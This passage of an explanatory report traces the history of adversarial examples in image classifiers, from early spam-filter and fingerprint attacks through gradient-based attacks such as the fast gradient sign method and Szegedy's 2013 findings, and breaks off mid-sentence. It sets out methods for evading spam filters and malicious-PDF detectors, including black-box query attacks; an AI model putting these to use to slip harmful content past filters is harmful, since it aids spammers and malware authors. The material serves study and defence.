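# Why researchers began to study adversarial examples in image classifiers, and how their reasons shaped the field

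## What adversarial examples are and why anyone would study them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs given to image classifiers, which are programs that pick one label for a picture from a fixed list. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of university lecture notes, includes an illustration in which faint noise added to a picture of a pig makes a classifier label it "airliner", though a person still sees the same pig.

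Security researchers had worked on hostile inputs to spam filters for about a decade when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in neural networks for images in 2013. Interest then grew fast. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject published in two years.

### From pixels to a loss, and from a loss to an attack

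To a computer, a picture is a table of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A grey pixel has one number and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. The simplest classifier multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a course on computer vision, has an example small enough to check by hand: four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three possible labels, cat, dog and ship. Each label has one weight per pixel and a constant called the bias. The cat score is

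0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum with other weights gives 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship (the slide shows 61.95, which leaves out the bias). The classifier picks the label with the highest score, so its answer is "dog". A modern neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and still produces one score per label.

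Training requires a measure of how wrong the scores are, called the loss. The usual method turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. In another example from the lecture, a picture of a cat gets 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and almost zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, here −log(0.13), or 2.04. If cat had received 0.87, the loss would have been about 0.14.

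The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that number increases. In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights. A program computes the gradient, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images. An attacker can run almost the same calculation. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker holds the weights fixed, treats the pixels as the adjustable numbers, and moves them in the direction that *raises* the loss. If θ stands for the weights, x for the image and y for its correct label, training adjusts θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y), while the attacker chooses a small change δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

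The simplest recipe for δ comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and its name is the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

The method changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, increasing it where the slope is positive and decreasing it where the slope is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε set at 0.25. People can still read digits altered that much, but one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of this kind and after each one brings the image back within the allowed limit.

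Such a small change in each pixel can matter partly because the effects add up across many inputs. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who may move each pixel by at most 8 levels can close only about 36 of the 377 points by which "dog" leads "ship". But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a single weighted sum with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attacker's total effect is ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. Suppose that the weights average 0.01 in size and that each input, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 8/255. Four inputs then shift the score by about 0.001. With 150,528 inputs, the number in a fairly small colour photograph, the shift is about 47, whereas a gap of 1.9 points was enough to separate 13% from 87% in the softmax example above. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was also the main reason deep networks are vulnerable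 to adversarial examples, an explanation that Mądry and colleagues present as one hypothesis.

### How large a change is

Researchers usually measure how small a change is with one of three mathematical measures, called norms. The L0 norm counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm.

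Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of them by about 0.031. If the attacker uses the whole budget everywhere, the L0 size of the change is 150,528 and its L2 size is

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2.

Now suppose the attacker instead turns a patch of 7 by 7 pixels from black to white. This changes 147 values by 1 each, so the L2 size is √147, or about 12.1, practically the same as for the first change. The patch is about 32 times as large in L-infinity terms and about a thousand times smaller in L0 terms. The first change looks like faint grain over the whole picture, and the second looks like a white square. A claim that a model withstands "small changes" therefore means little until its author names the norm and the budget.

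All three norms are used on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. That is safe enough for a tiny budget, but the norms are poor measures of what people notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image shifted sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would see the difference, yet for most images the change is large in all three norms.

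### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to specify one even when they have no real attacker in mind, because without it no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, so that a cat must come out as a dog and a truck would count as failure. (Biggio and Roli keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, as older security papers did, and call the choice of a wrong label "error-specific". The image papers mostly ignore this.)

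Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, or has limited knowledge of the model in some other way. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. That is often enough to gather similar pictures, train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full knowledge and send the results to the real target. This method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge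 also withstands one with partial knowledge, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since the nineteenth century and call it Kerckhoffs' principle.

In most image papers, the attacker can edit the digital file within a perturbation budget. A physical attack changes a real object, such as a road sign or a pair of glasses, and has to work despite the effects of the camera, lighting and viewing angle. Mądry and colleagues mention adversarial images that still fooled a model after being printed and photographed, and 3D-printed objects that fooled a model from many angles. Security researchers call both digital and physical attacks evasion, because the attacker leaves the trained model alone and feeds it an input that it will misclassify. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data.

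Once the threat model is fixed, a tester can report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Finding the worst possible change to an image usually takes too much computation, so testers run the best attack they have, and a better attack can only lower the figure. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score against one fixed attack matters only to the extent that the attack would have found errors if they were there.

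Adversarial training is the most direct way to raise robust accuracy. At each step, the training program builds adversarial examples against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify those examples correctly. This means choosing the θ that minimises the average, over the training images, of the *largest* loss that any allowed δ can cause. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier this way, its error on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size gave errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbations. These 2014 figures are for a one-step attack and do not measure safety against stronger ones.

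### A broad and a narrow definition

Under the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopt, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a slightly altered version of an image that the model had classified correctly. A norm measures the size of the alteration, and a budget limits it. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers drop the condition that the model classified the original correctly and require only that the model's label change.

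Spammers have long put their advertisements into pictures that they draw from scratch and blur with noise, so that filters cannot read the text. Such a picture is an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because the narrow sense requires an original image from which to measure a distance. Whether the white square from the worked example fits the narrow definition depends on which norm the researcher picked. A defence can therefore succeed completely by the narrow definition and still leave a model open to most of the inputs that the broad one covers. Researchers later argued over whether work on the narrow kind should be called "security".

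### Five reasons for the research

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying defences: to protect against real attackers, to test worst-case reliability, and to measure the gap between machine and human abilities. Other papers add two more, to improve generalisation and to advance AI safety.

- Some researchers want to defend a system against people who gain by fooling it, for instance by getting a forbidden image past a content filter or a malicious program past a virus detector.
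- Others care about reliability in safety-critical use, attacker or no attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose behaviour in the worst situation is worth knowing even if nobody would try to make it crash.
- A third group wants to understand how networks differ from human vision, since a model that beats people on ordinary test images can drop to the level of guessing after changes that would trouble no human viewer.
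- Adversarial examples may also help a model to generalise, that is, to do better on ordinary images it has never met. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error of one digit classifier on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84% by adversarial training.
- In AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, researchers have used image classifiers as a small, measurable case of a larger problem: getting a system to behave as intended on every input, including the ones chosen to break it.

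A researcher's reason for studying adversarial examples affects how they should do the work. Someone who protects a particular spam filter can reasonably test it against an attacker who has no access to the model. Someone who wants the worst case for a car's vision system has no reason to limit the attacker, because the "attacker" is only a search method for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues explain why such a method is useful. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. When the reason is security, it matters a good deal whether the attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues concede that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, although papers in the field often cite that threat. Mądry and Kolter begin their conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, with a reliability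 problem that involves no attacker. The data a model receives in use differ from its training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

### Motive, money and effect

"Why did researchers study this?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The motives researchers state in their papers are the easiest to document. They show how researchers justified the work when they published it, which may or may not be why they began. Gilmer and colleagues found many papers that discussed security without describing a realistic attacker, and asked researchers to be more explicit about their reasons.

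To learn why a funder supported a piece of research, we need the funder's own documents, such as calls for proposals, programme descriptions and budgets. An acknowledgement at the end of a paper shows who paid for the work, but it is poor evidence of what the funder hoped to get and even weaker evidence of the scientist's motives, because a military agency and a vision scientist can want the same experiment for unrelated reasons.

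The effect on the work means which attacks and perturbation budgets researchers adopted, what they measured, and whether any classifiers became harder to fool. This effect can differ greatly from what researchers intended. Goodfellow and colleagues presented their fast version of adversarial training largely as a way to lower ordinary test error, but by 2018 Mądry and colleagues were teaching adversarial training as a principled defence against attack. Work labelled as safety research also may not improve safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability, and found that the answer for adversarial robustness depends on the benchmark. Some may mostly measure general capability, while others seem to capture something separate.

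## Spam filters, fingerprint readers and military target recognition before 2013

People try to fool fingerprint readers, spam filters and programs that look for tanks in aerial pictures, so the developers of these systems dealt with deliberately misleading inputs years before anyone reported adversarial examples for deep networks. Most of this early work concerned text or network traffic, but some of it used images, and two papers on handwritten digits closely resembled later research on images.

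### Gelatin fingers and pictures of text

By 2002, patents described ways to check that a finger was alive, but manufacturers of fingerprint readers usually didn't say whether their products included such a check, and hardly anyone published security tests. *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002) tested 11 devices with optical or capacitive sensors, using fake fingers made of gelatin, which is cheap and easy to buy. The researchers cast the fakes in moulds made either by pressing a live finger into the mould material or from an image of a print left on a surface such as glass. The second method did not require the cooperation of the finger's owner. The devices accepted the fakes at what the researchers call extremely high rates.

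This was a physical attack, but it differs from an adversarial image because a gelatin finger carries the owner's real ridge pattern. The matching software compares the patterns correctly, but the device fails to distinguish gelatin from skin.

Image spam, which criminals invented, is closer to the later image attacks. Spammers put their advertisements in pictures to get past text filters. Biggio and Roli date the trick to 2005, and very large volumes followed in 2006 and 2007. Defenders first stored a short code, called a hash, for each known spam picture and blocked any picture with the same hash. They also used optical character recognition software to extract the text from pictures and ran that text through the ordinary filter. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures. Noise that differs from copy to copy can change the hash, and noise across the letters confuses the character-recognition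 software, while a person can still read the advertisement. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the noise resembled the patterns in CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites used to keep out spammers' programs. Defenders responded with classifiers trained on low-level visual features, and image spam later declined.

Image spam is good evidence that there was a practical security reason to study adversarial examples, because real attackers were altering images to make money. But they didn't need gradients or small perturbations, because they didn't care whether a picture looked odd as long as customers could read it.

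### Spam filtering as a game

Spammers and filter designers each waited for the other to act and then adapted. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wanted to automate part of this work by predicting the attacker's next move. Biggio and Roli consider it the first paper in the field.

The paper's abstract lists surveillance and counter-terrorism as applications, along with spam, computer intrusion and fraud. Its introduction adds aerial surveillance, "where targets are camouflaged with increasing sophistication", as well as web search, file sharing and comparison shopping. A list of future projects includes face recognition. However, the experiments are all about spam, partly because spam data were easy to get, unlike data from many of the other domains.

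Dalvi and colleagues set up a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains utility from correct answers and loses it from wrong ones, and may also lose some by measuring features. Adversary gains utility when a malicious item passes as innocent, but loses some for each feature it changes. A spammer who rewrites an email until it no longer sells anything loses more from the changes than they gain by getting past the filter.

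The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. For each feature, such as the presence of a word, the filter estimates how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail and takes the logarithm of that ratio. It adds up the logarithms and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Adversary's best move is then a small optimisation problem:

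minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to (total fall in the score) ≥ (the message's distance above the threshold).

Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.5. The spammer needs 12 extra words. If each word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, adding them is worthwhile. If the message needed 30 words, the cost would exceed the value, and the spammer would send it unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues call the cheapest successful alteration the "minimum cost camouflage". Image researchers later searched for almost the same thing, the nearest input that gets a different label, but measured the change with a norm instead of a cost.

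Classifier can make the same calculation as Adversary. When a message x′ arrives, it asks which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and it adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ after tampering | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that Adversary would change into x′.

A message that looks innocent by a narrow margin, thanks to a few unusually innocent words, now becomes suspicious.

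One data set held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. At the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, 408 messages got past the ordinary filter and 164 got past the new one. Tampering could also reduce false alarms. A spammer who follows the best strategy seldom sends a message unaltered, so the new filter can let through some legitimate mail that looks like unaltered spam.

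These figures depend on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, and the spammer believes the filter is unaware of the attack, so the filter faced exactly the attacker it was designed for. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated version in which the spammer could add words, and it never settled down. Once the filter stopped treating the most useful innocent words as signs of legitimate email, the spammer dropped them. The filter then went back to treating them as innocent, and the spammer started using them again.

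### An attacker who can only send test messages

Real spammers do not have the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied what we would now call a black-box attack. Their attacker can send any message to an account behind the filter and see whether it arrives. The attacker also starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

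The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then turns the blocked message into the accepted one, changing a single feature at a time and testing each version. When the verdict flips, the feature changed last must matter to the filter. For a linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value, the attacker can then place a message very near the boundary between blocked and accepted messages and test how far each other feature must move to flip the verdict, which gives the relative weights. Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

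In Lowd and Meek's model, the best attack on a linear classifier changes only the feature with the most influence per unit of penalty, because the model penalizes the sum of the changes. The fast gradient sign method instead spreads faint grain over a whole image, which can also be optimal against a linear classifier under an L-infinity limit. That limit applies only to the largest change, so the attacker can change every other pixel by the same amount without exceeding it.

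Word features are harder for the attacker, because a word is either in the message or not. Even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by not trying to learn the whole filter. Their program starts from the accepted message and counts the words that differ between it and the spam the attacker wants to send. It then tries to undo single changes, or to replace two changes with one, and keeps each new version that the filter still accepts. They proved that the result needs at most twice as many changes as the minimum required to get past the filter.

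They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled by hand. The attacker had a dictionary of 23,000 English words. Disguising a message took a median of 23 word changes and about 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 test messages against a maximum entropy model. When the attacker used a list of the 1,000 most common words instead, the attack needed more changes (34 and 12) but far fewer test messages (about 25,000 and 10,000). The medians exclude runs in which the program never found a first useful word, which made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the maximum entropy model.

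Lowd and Meek's method needed tens of thousands of test emails to disguise one message, enough that a provider might notice. They had designed it to be easy to analyse and expected that domain knowledge would cut the number considerably. They also responded to the objection that they were solving the spammers' problem for them, arguing that the weaknesses of current classifiers could be fixed only by learning what they were.

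In a 2004 talk, the programmer John Graham-Cumming described an attack on spam filters that he called "Bayes vs. Bayes". The spammer trains a second filter on the target's responses and uses it to find words that get spam through. Later black-box attacks on image classifiers used substitute models in the same way.

### A classification of attacks

By 2006 there were enough separate attacks to need classifying. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), written with funding from the National Science Foundation and the research agency of the US Department of Homeland Security, sorted them by three questions.

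- Does the attacker influence the training data? The paper calls poisoning attacks *causative* and evasion attacks *exploratory*.
- Does the attacker need one particular item to get through, or will any item do? The paper calls the first kind targeted and the second indiscriminate, and treats them as the ends of a scale.
- Does the attacker want to slip past the system or make it useless? An *integrity* attack gets something harmful accepted. An *availability* attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that people have to switch the system off.

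The paper's running example is an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. In the paper's terms, nearly all the image attacks in this report are exploratory integrity attacks, which make up only part of its table of eight attack types.

Barreno and colleagues also worked out how hard it would be to poison one very simple detector. The detector accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of its past data and keeps retraining on whatever it accepts. An attacker feeds it points just inside the edge, which drags the average towards a harmful item. If the detector starts with N honest points and the attacker wants to move the centre by D radii, the number of attack points must be at least

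N × (e^D − 1).

With 1,000 legitimate data points, an attacker needs at least 1,718 attack points to shift the detector by one radius, and about 19,000 to shift it by three. Because the analysis assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge and controls all new data, it provides the kind of bound that later researchers wanted for image classifiers. However, it covers a detector that the paper describes as not state of the art. The paper also proposes other defences, such as randomising the decision boundary or feeding the attacker false information, but presents them as speculative.

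In the longer journal version, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the classification to plan attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. They argued that anyone who hopes to use machine learning as a general tool has to find out how it performs under adversarial conditions.

### Deleted pixels and altered digits

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained image classifiers against a worst-case opponent eight years before Goodfellow and colleagues did. They were concerned mainly with inputs that go missing after training, rather than with attackers. In one example, a few pixels die over the years in a camera connected to a face-recognition system, and a classifier that relies heavily on one of those pixels will perform worse. They also mention brains, which keep working although thousands of neurons die each day, and spam, where a telltale word such as "hurricane"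 may disappear from next month's messages.

Nobody can know in advance which pixels will fail, and it might be wrong to assume that they fail at random, so Globerson and Roweis prepared for the most harmful failures. They imagined an opponent who could set up to K features of each input to zero, and trained the classifier to minimise its loss after the worst such deletion.

Let x be an image, w the weights, and y its label, +1 or −1. The classifier answers +1 if the weighted sum of the pixels, w · x, is positive. The product y(w · x) is therefore positive when the answer is right, and larger when it is right by a wider margin. The hinge loss is zero if this margin is at least 1, and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. The training problem is

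minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C × Σ (worst hinge loss for each image after K deletions).

The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two terms.

The opponent's choice is easy to calculate because each pixel contributes y × (its weight) × (its value) to the margin, and the opponent deletes the K pixels with the largest contributions. Suppose four pixels contribute 3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in one classifier, for a margin of 3.5, and 0.8 each in another, for a margin of 3.2. Deleting the largest contribution from each leaves the first classifier with a margin of 0.5 and a hinge loss of 0.5, and the second with a margin of 2.4 and no loss. Training against deletion therefore favours classifiers that spread their weight over many pixels.

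This problem has the same structure as adversarial training. Globerson and Roweis could solve it exactly because their classifier was linear. They rewrote the opponent's maximisation as a minimisation and combined it with the outer minimisation into a single quadratic program, a standard type of problem with reliable solvers. This rewriting doesn't work for a deep network, so adversarial training uses the best change that an attack finds. Their exact method was practical only for about a thousand images with about a thousand features each.

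They first tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test data, an ordinary support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss) made more mistakes, while the robust version's error hardly changed.

The digit experiments used MNIST images, with 50 training examples of each digit. Globerson and Roweis chose 12 pairs of digits that an ordinary support vector machine confused more than 5% of the time, such as 4 and 9. They trained on intact images and tested on images with up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted. They also printed three images from which the opponent had deleted 50 pixels each. In these, a 5 looked much like a 3, an 8 like a 5, and a 9 like a 7.

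In those pictures, the opponent erased the strokes that tell one digit from another, so a person might hesitate as well. In the later deep-network examples, the label changes while a person sees no difference. Security researchers still saw the deletion method as related to their work. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) lists it among the responses to "adversarial data manipulation", although the method's inventors had started with the problem of dead pixels.

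In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues brought gradients and a security motive together in a paper on evading classifiers at test time. They wanted to vet the classifiers used in security-sensitive applications before attackers did. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones, and let x₀ be the attacker's original. The attack is to

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

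The first term pushes the score towards "legitimate". The sum measures how closely x resembles n known legitimate samples xᵢ. In it, k is a bell-shaped function that is largest when x is near a sample, h is the width of that function, and λ sets the weight given to the resemblance. The constraint is a perturbation budget. The program follows the gradient downhill in small steps.

They illustrated the attack with MNIST digits, treating threes as malicious inputs and sevens as legitimate ones. With λ, the weight on resemblance to legitimate inputs, set to zero, the attack altered a three until the classifier labeled it a seven, though it did not look like one. With a larger λ, the altered three began to resemble a real seven. The attack includes the resemblance term because a classifier's score can be unreliable far from its training data, and a search that follows only the score may get stuck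 there. The practical target was a detector of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could easily add objects to a file but could not remove them without risking damage. Biggio and Roli also credit the 2013 work with first demonstrating that such attacks transfer from one learning algorithm to another.

### Camouflage, decoys and the tank story

Developers of military target recognition had an opponent from the start. Automatic target recognition means finding and identifying vehicles or other targets in images from cameras, heat sensors or radar, and armies had hidden their vehicles from human observers long before computers were used to find them. Camouflage fits the game of Dalvi and colleagues well, since the enemy works to make a harmful object look harmless. The game does not cover decoys, which are harmless objects made to look like targets, because Dalvi and colleagues left opponents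 who deliberately cause false alarms to future work.

The developers worried at least as much about changed conditions. In the 1990s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called MSTAR to recognise ground vehicles in radar images. Its evaluators tested recognisers on images much like the training images, and separately under what they called "extended operating conditions", which included a new viewing angle, a turned turret, a different version of the same vehicle, and partial cover. Some of these changes can happen without an enemy, and researchers today would call them distribution shift. The evaluators evidently did not expect a good score on familiar images to show how well a recogniser would work in the field.

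The best-known story about target recognition is also about changed conditions. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network correctly classified every photograph that the researchers had held back from training, but failed on new ones. The tank photographs came from days with one kind of weather and the empty forests from days with another, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

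Versions of the tank story disagree even on the weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, put the tanks in sunshine in their 1992 telling, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put them under cloud in 2008. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many more versions and found no report, data set or named project behind any of them. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published work in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but their paper reports no such failure. The closest to a witness is the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled a talk in Los Angeles around 1960 about a network that detected tanks. By his account, he stood up afterwards and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Even if he remembered this correctly half a century later, his suggestion does not establish that any network failed in this way.

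The mistake in the story is plausible, since classifiers do pick up accidental cues in their training data. But the story isn't evidence that the Army learned this lesson from a failed tank detector. It also involves no adversary, so even if it were true, it would belong more to the history of distribution shift than to the history of deliberate attacks.

### When the field began

Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers treat adversarial machine learning as if it had started in 2014, when the findings of Szegedy and colleagues became widely known. They date it to 2004. Besides earlier papers, they cite a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference; a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*; and an annual workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017.

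They have a stake in this, since much of the overlooked work is their own, but the record supports them on the field as a whole. By the end of 2006, researchers had published work on minimum-cost attacks, black-box queries and worst-case training, as well as a general classification of attacks. The 2013 evasion paper added gradient descent on images under a distance limit.

Their claim that the early spam attacks were "the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers" is also fair, if a message that stays readable counts as unchanged. But anyone could see a spammer's twenty extra words. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that a highly accurate network for photographs would change its answer after an alteration that people could not see, and this is what surprised researchers in computer vision.

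The deep-learning work of 2013 seems to have developed independently of the security papers, judging by what Szegedy and colleagues wrote. They presented their result as a counter-intuitive property of neural networks and compared it to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of collecting the images that a detector gets wrong and training on them again. Biggio and Roli also describe the two lines of work as independent, and they criticize the newer one for rediscovering phenomena already known from the older one. Even the closest predecessor had little time to influence the deep-learning work, because Biggio and colleagues presented their evasion paper in September 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs that December.

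## The surprise in image networks and the scientific reasons, 2013 to 2019

The paper that drew deep-learning researchers to adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), begins with a question about how to interpret neural networks. Networks had recently become the best programs for recognising objects in photographs, but a training program set their weights, and nobody could easily tell what the weights meant. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested the common assumptions that each unit inside a network stands for something and that a tiny change to an image does not change the network's answer.

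### What a single unit stands for

A unit is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes and passes to the next layer. Researchers had tried to interpret a unit by finding the images that gave it the highest values. If those images all contained a round stroke at the bottom, they concluded that the unit detected such strokes. Szegedy and colleagues repeated this with random mixtures of units, multiplying every unit in a layer by a random weight and adding up the results. They used a network trained on MNIST digits and AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. The images that maximised a random mixture had as much in common as those that maximised a single unit.

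They concluded that the information lies in the layer's values taken together and that single units have no special status. The evidence was informal because they judged similarity by looking at rows of pictures.

### An ostrich in every picture

The assumption about tiny changes seemed safer. A change too small to see does not turn a bus into something else, so a network that recognises the bus ought to recognise the altered picture too. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest image with a wrong label of their choice. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, and l is the chosen label, the problem is to

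minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The limits on the pixels form a "box", which gives the method its name, box-constrained optimisation. An exact solution is too hard to compute for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues therefore let a standard optimisation program called L-BFGS

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r still in the box.

Here c is the weight of the penalty for changing the image. They tried different values of c until they found a small change that still produced the label l. The program may not find the nearest such image, so the distances they report could be larger than the true minimum.

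They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. Their paper shows a column of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labels "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion (the square root of the average squared change per pixel value) was 0.006508 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels. Random noise did far less harm. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought a network's accuracy on images of digits to zero, but the network still classified 51% correctly after they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white and made the digits hard for people to read.

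Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network had its own accidental weak spots by giving the adversarial examples made for one digit classifier to others. The table shows the share that each classifier got wrong.

| Examples made for | Linear classifier | Smaller network | Larger network | Autoencoder-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Smaller network (two layers of 100 units) | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
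| Larger network (two layers of 200 units) | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder-based classifier | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

On the unaltered images, the linear classifier had an error of 6.7% and the other three had errors below 1%. The adversarial examples transferred unevenly between models. A fifth of those made for the larger network also fooled the smaller one, while those made for the linear classifier hardly affected the networks.

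Next they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained a network of the same shape on each. The smallest changes that fooled one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Two networks trained on separate sets of images therefore shared some weaknesses, which is hard to explain as an accident of one training set.

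### Reasons without an attacker

Szegedy and colleagues point to a contradiction and ask how a network that does well on new images can fail on images that look identical to them. They describe no attacker who would gain from a wrong label, and the examples are "adversarial" only in that a program searches for changes that cause errors.

They also hoped to train better networks. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly replaced part of it, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training data. The resulting network had a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. All these methods are regularisers, meaning that they discourage a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. The gain over dropout was about ten of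 MNIST's 10,000 test digits, and it appeared only when they made adversarial versions of the values inside the network as well as of the images.

Another part of the paper leads towards mathematical guarantees. For each of AlexNet's eight main layers, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the layer could enlarge a change in its input. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, nearly 800,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. Such a large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one would have ruled them out.

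The researchers suggested that adversarial examples might exist because they are so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to every real number. They said they did not understand how often such examples occur.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this view a year later. They steadily changed an image of a digit along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and tracked the classifier's scores. The wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line instead of isolated points, so the direction of a change seemed to matter much more than exactly where it ended.

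They blamed linearity, which lets small, well-aimed changes add up across many inputs, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. Take 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.001, and a change of 2/255 to each input, which nobody would notice. If every change has the sign that raises the score, the total shift is

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

If the signs are random, the typical shift is

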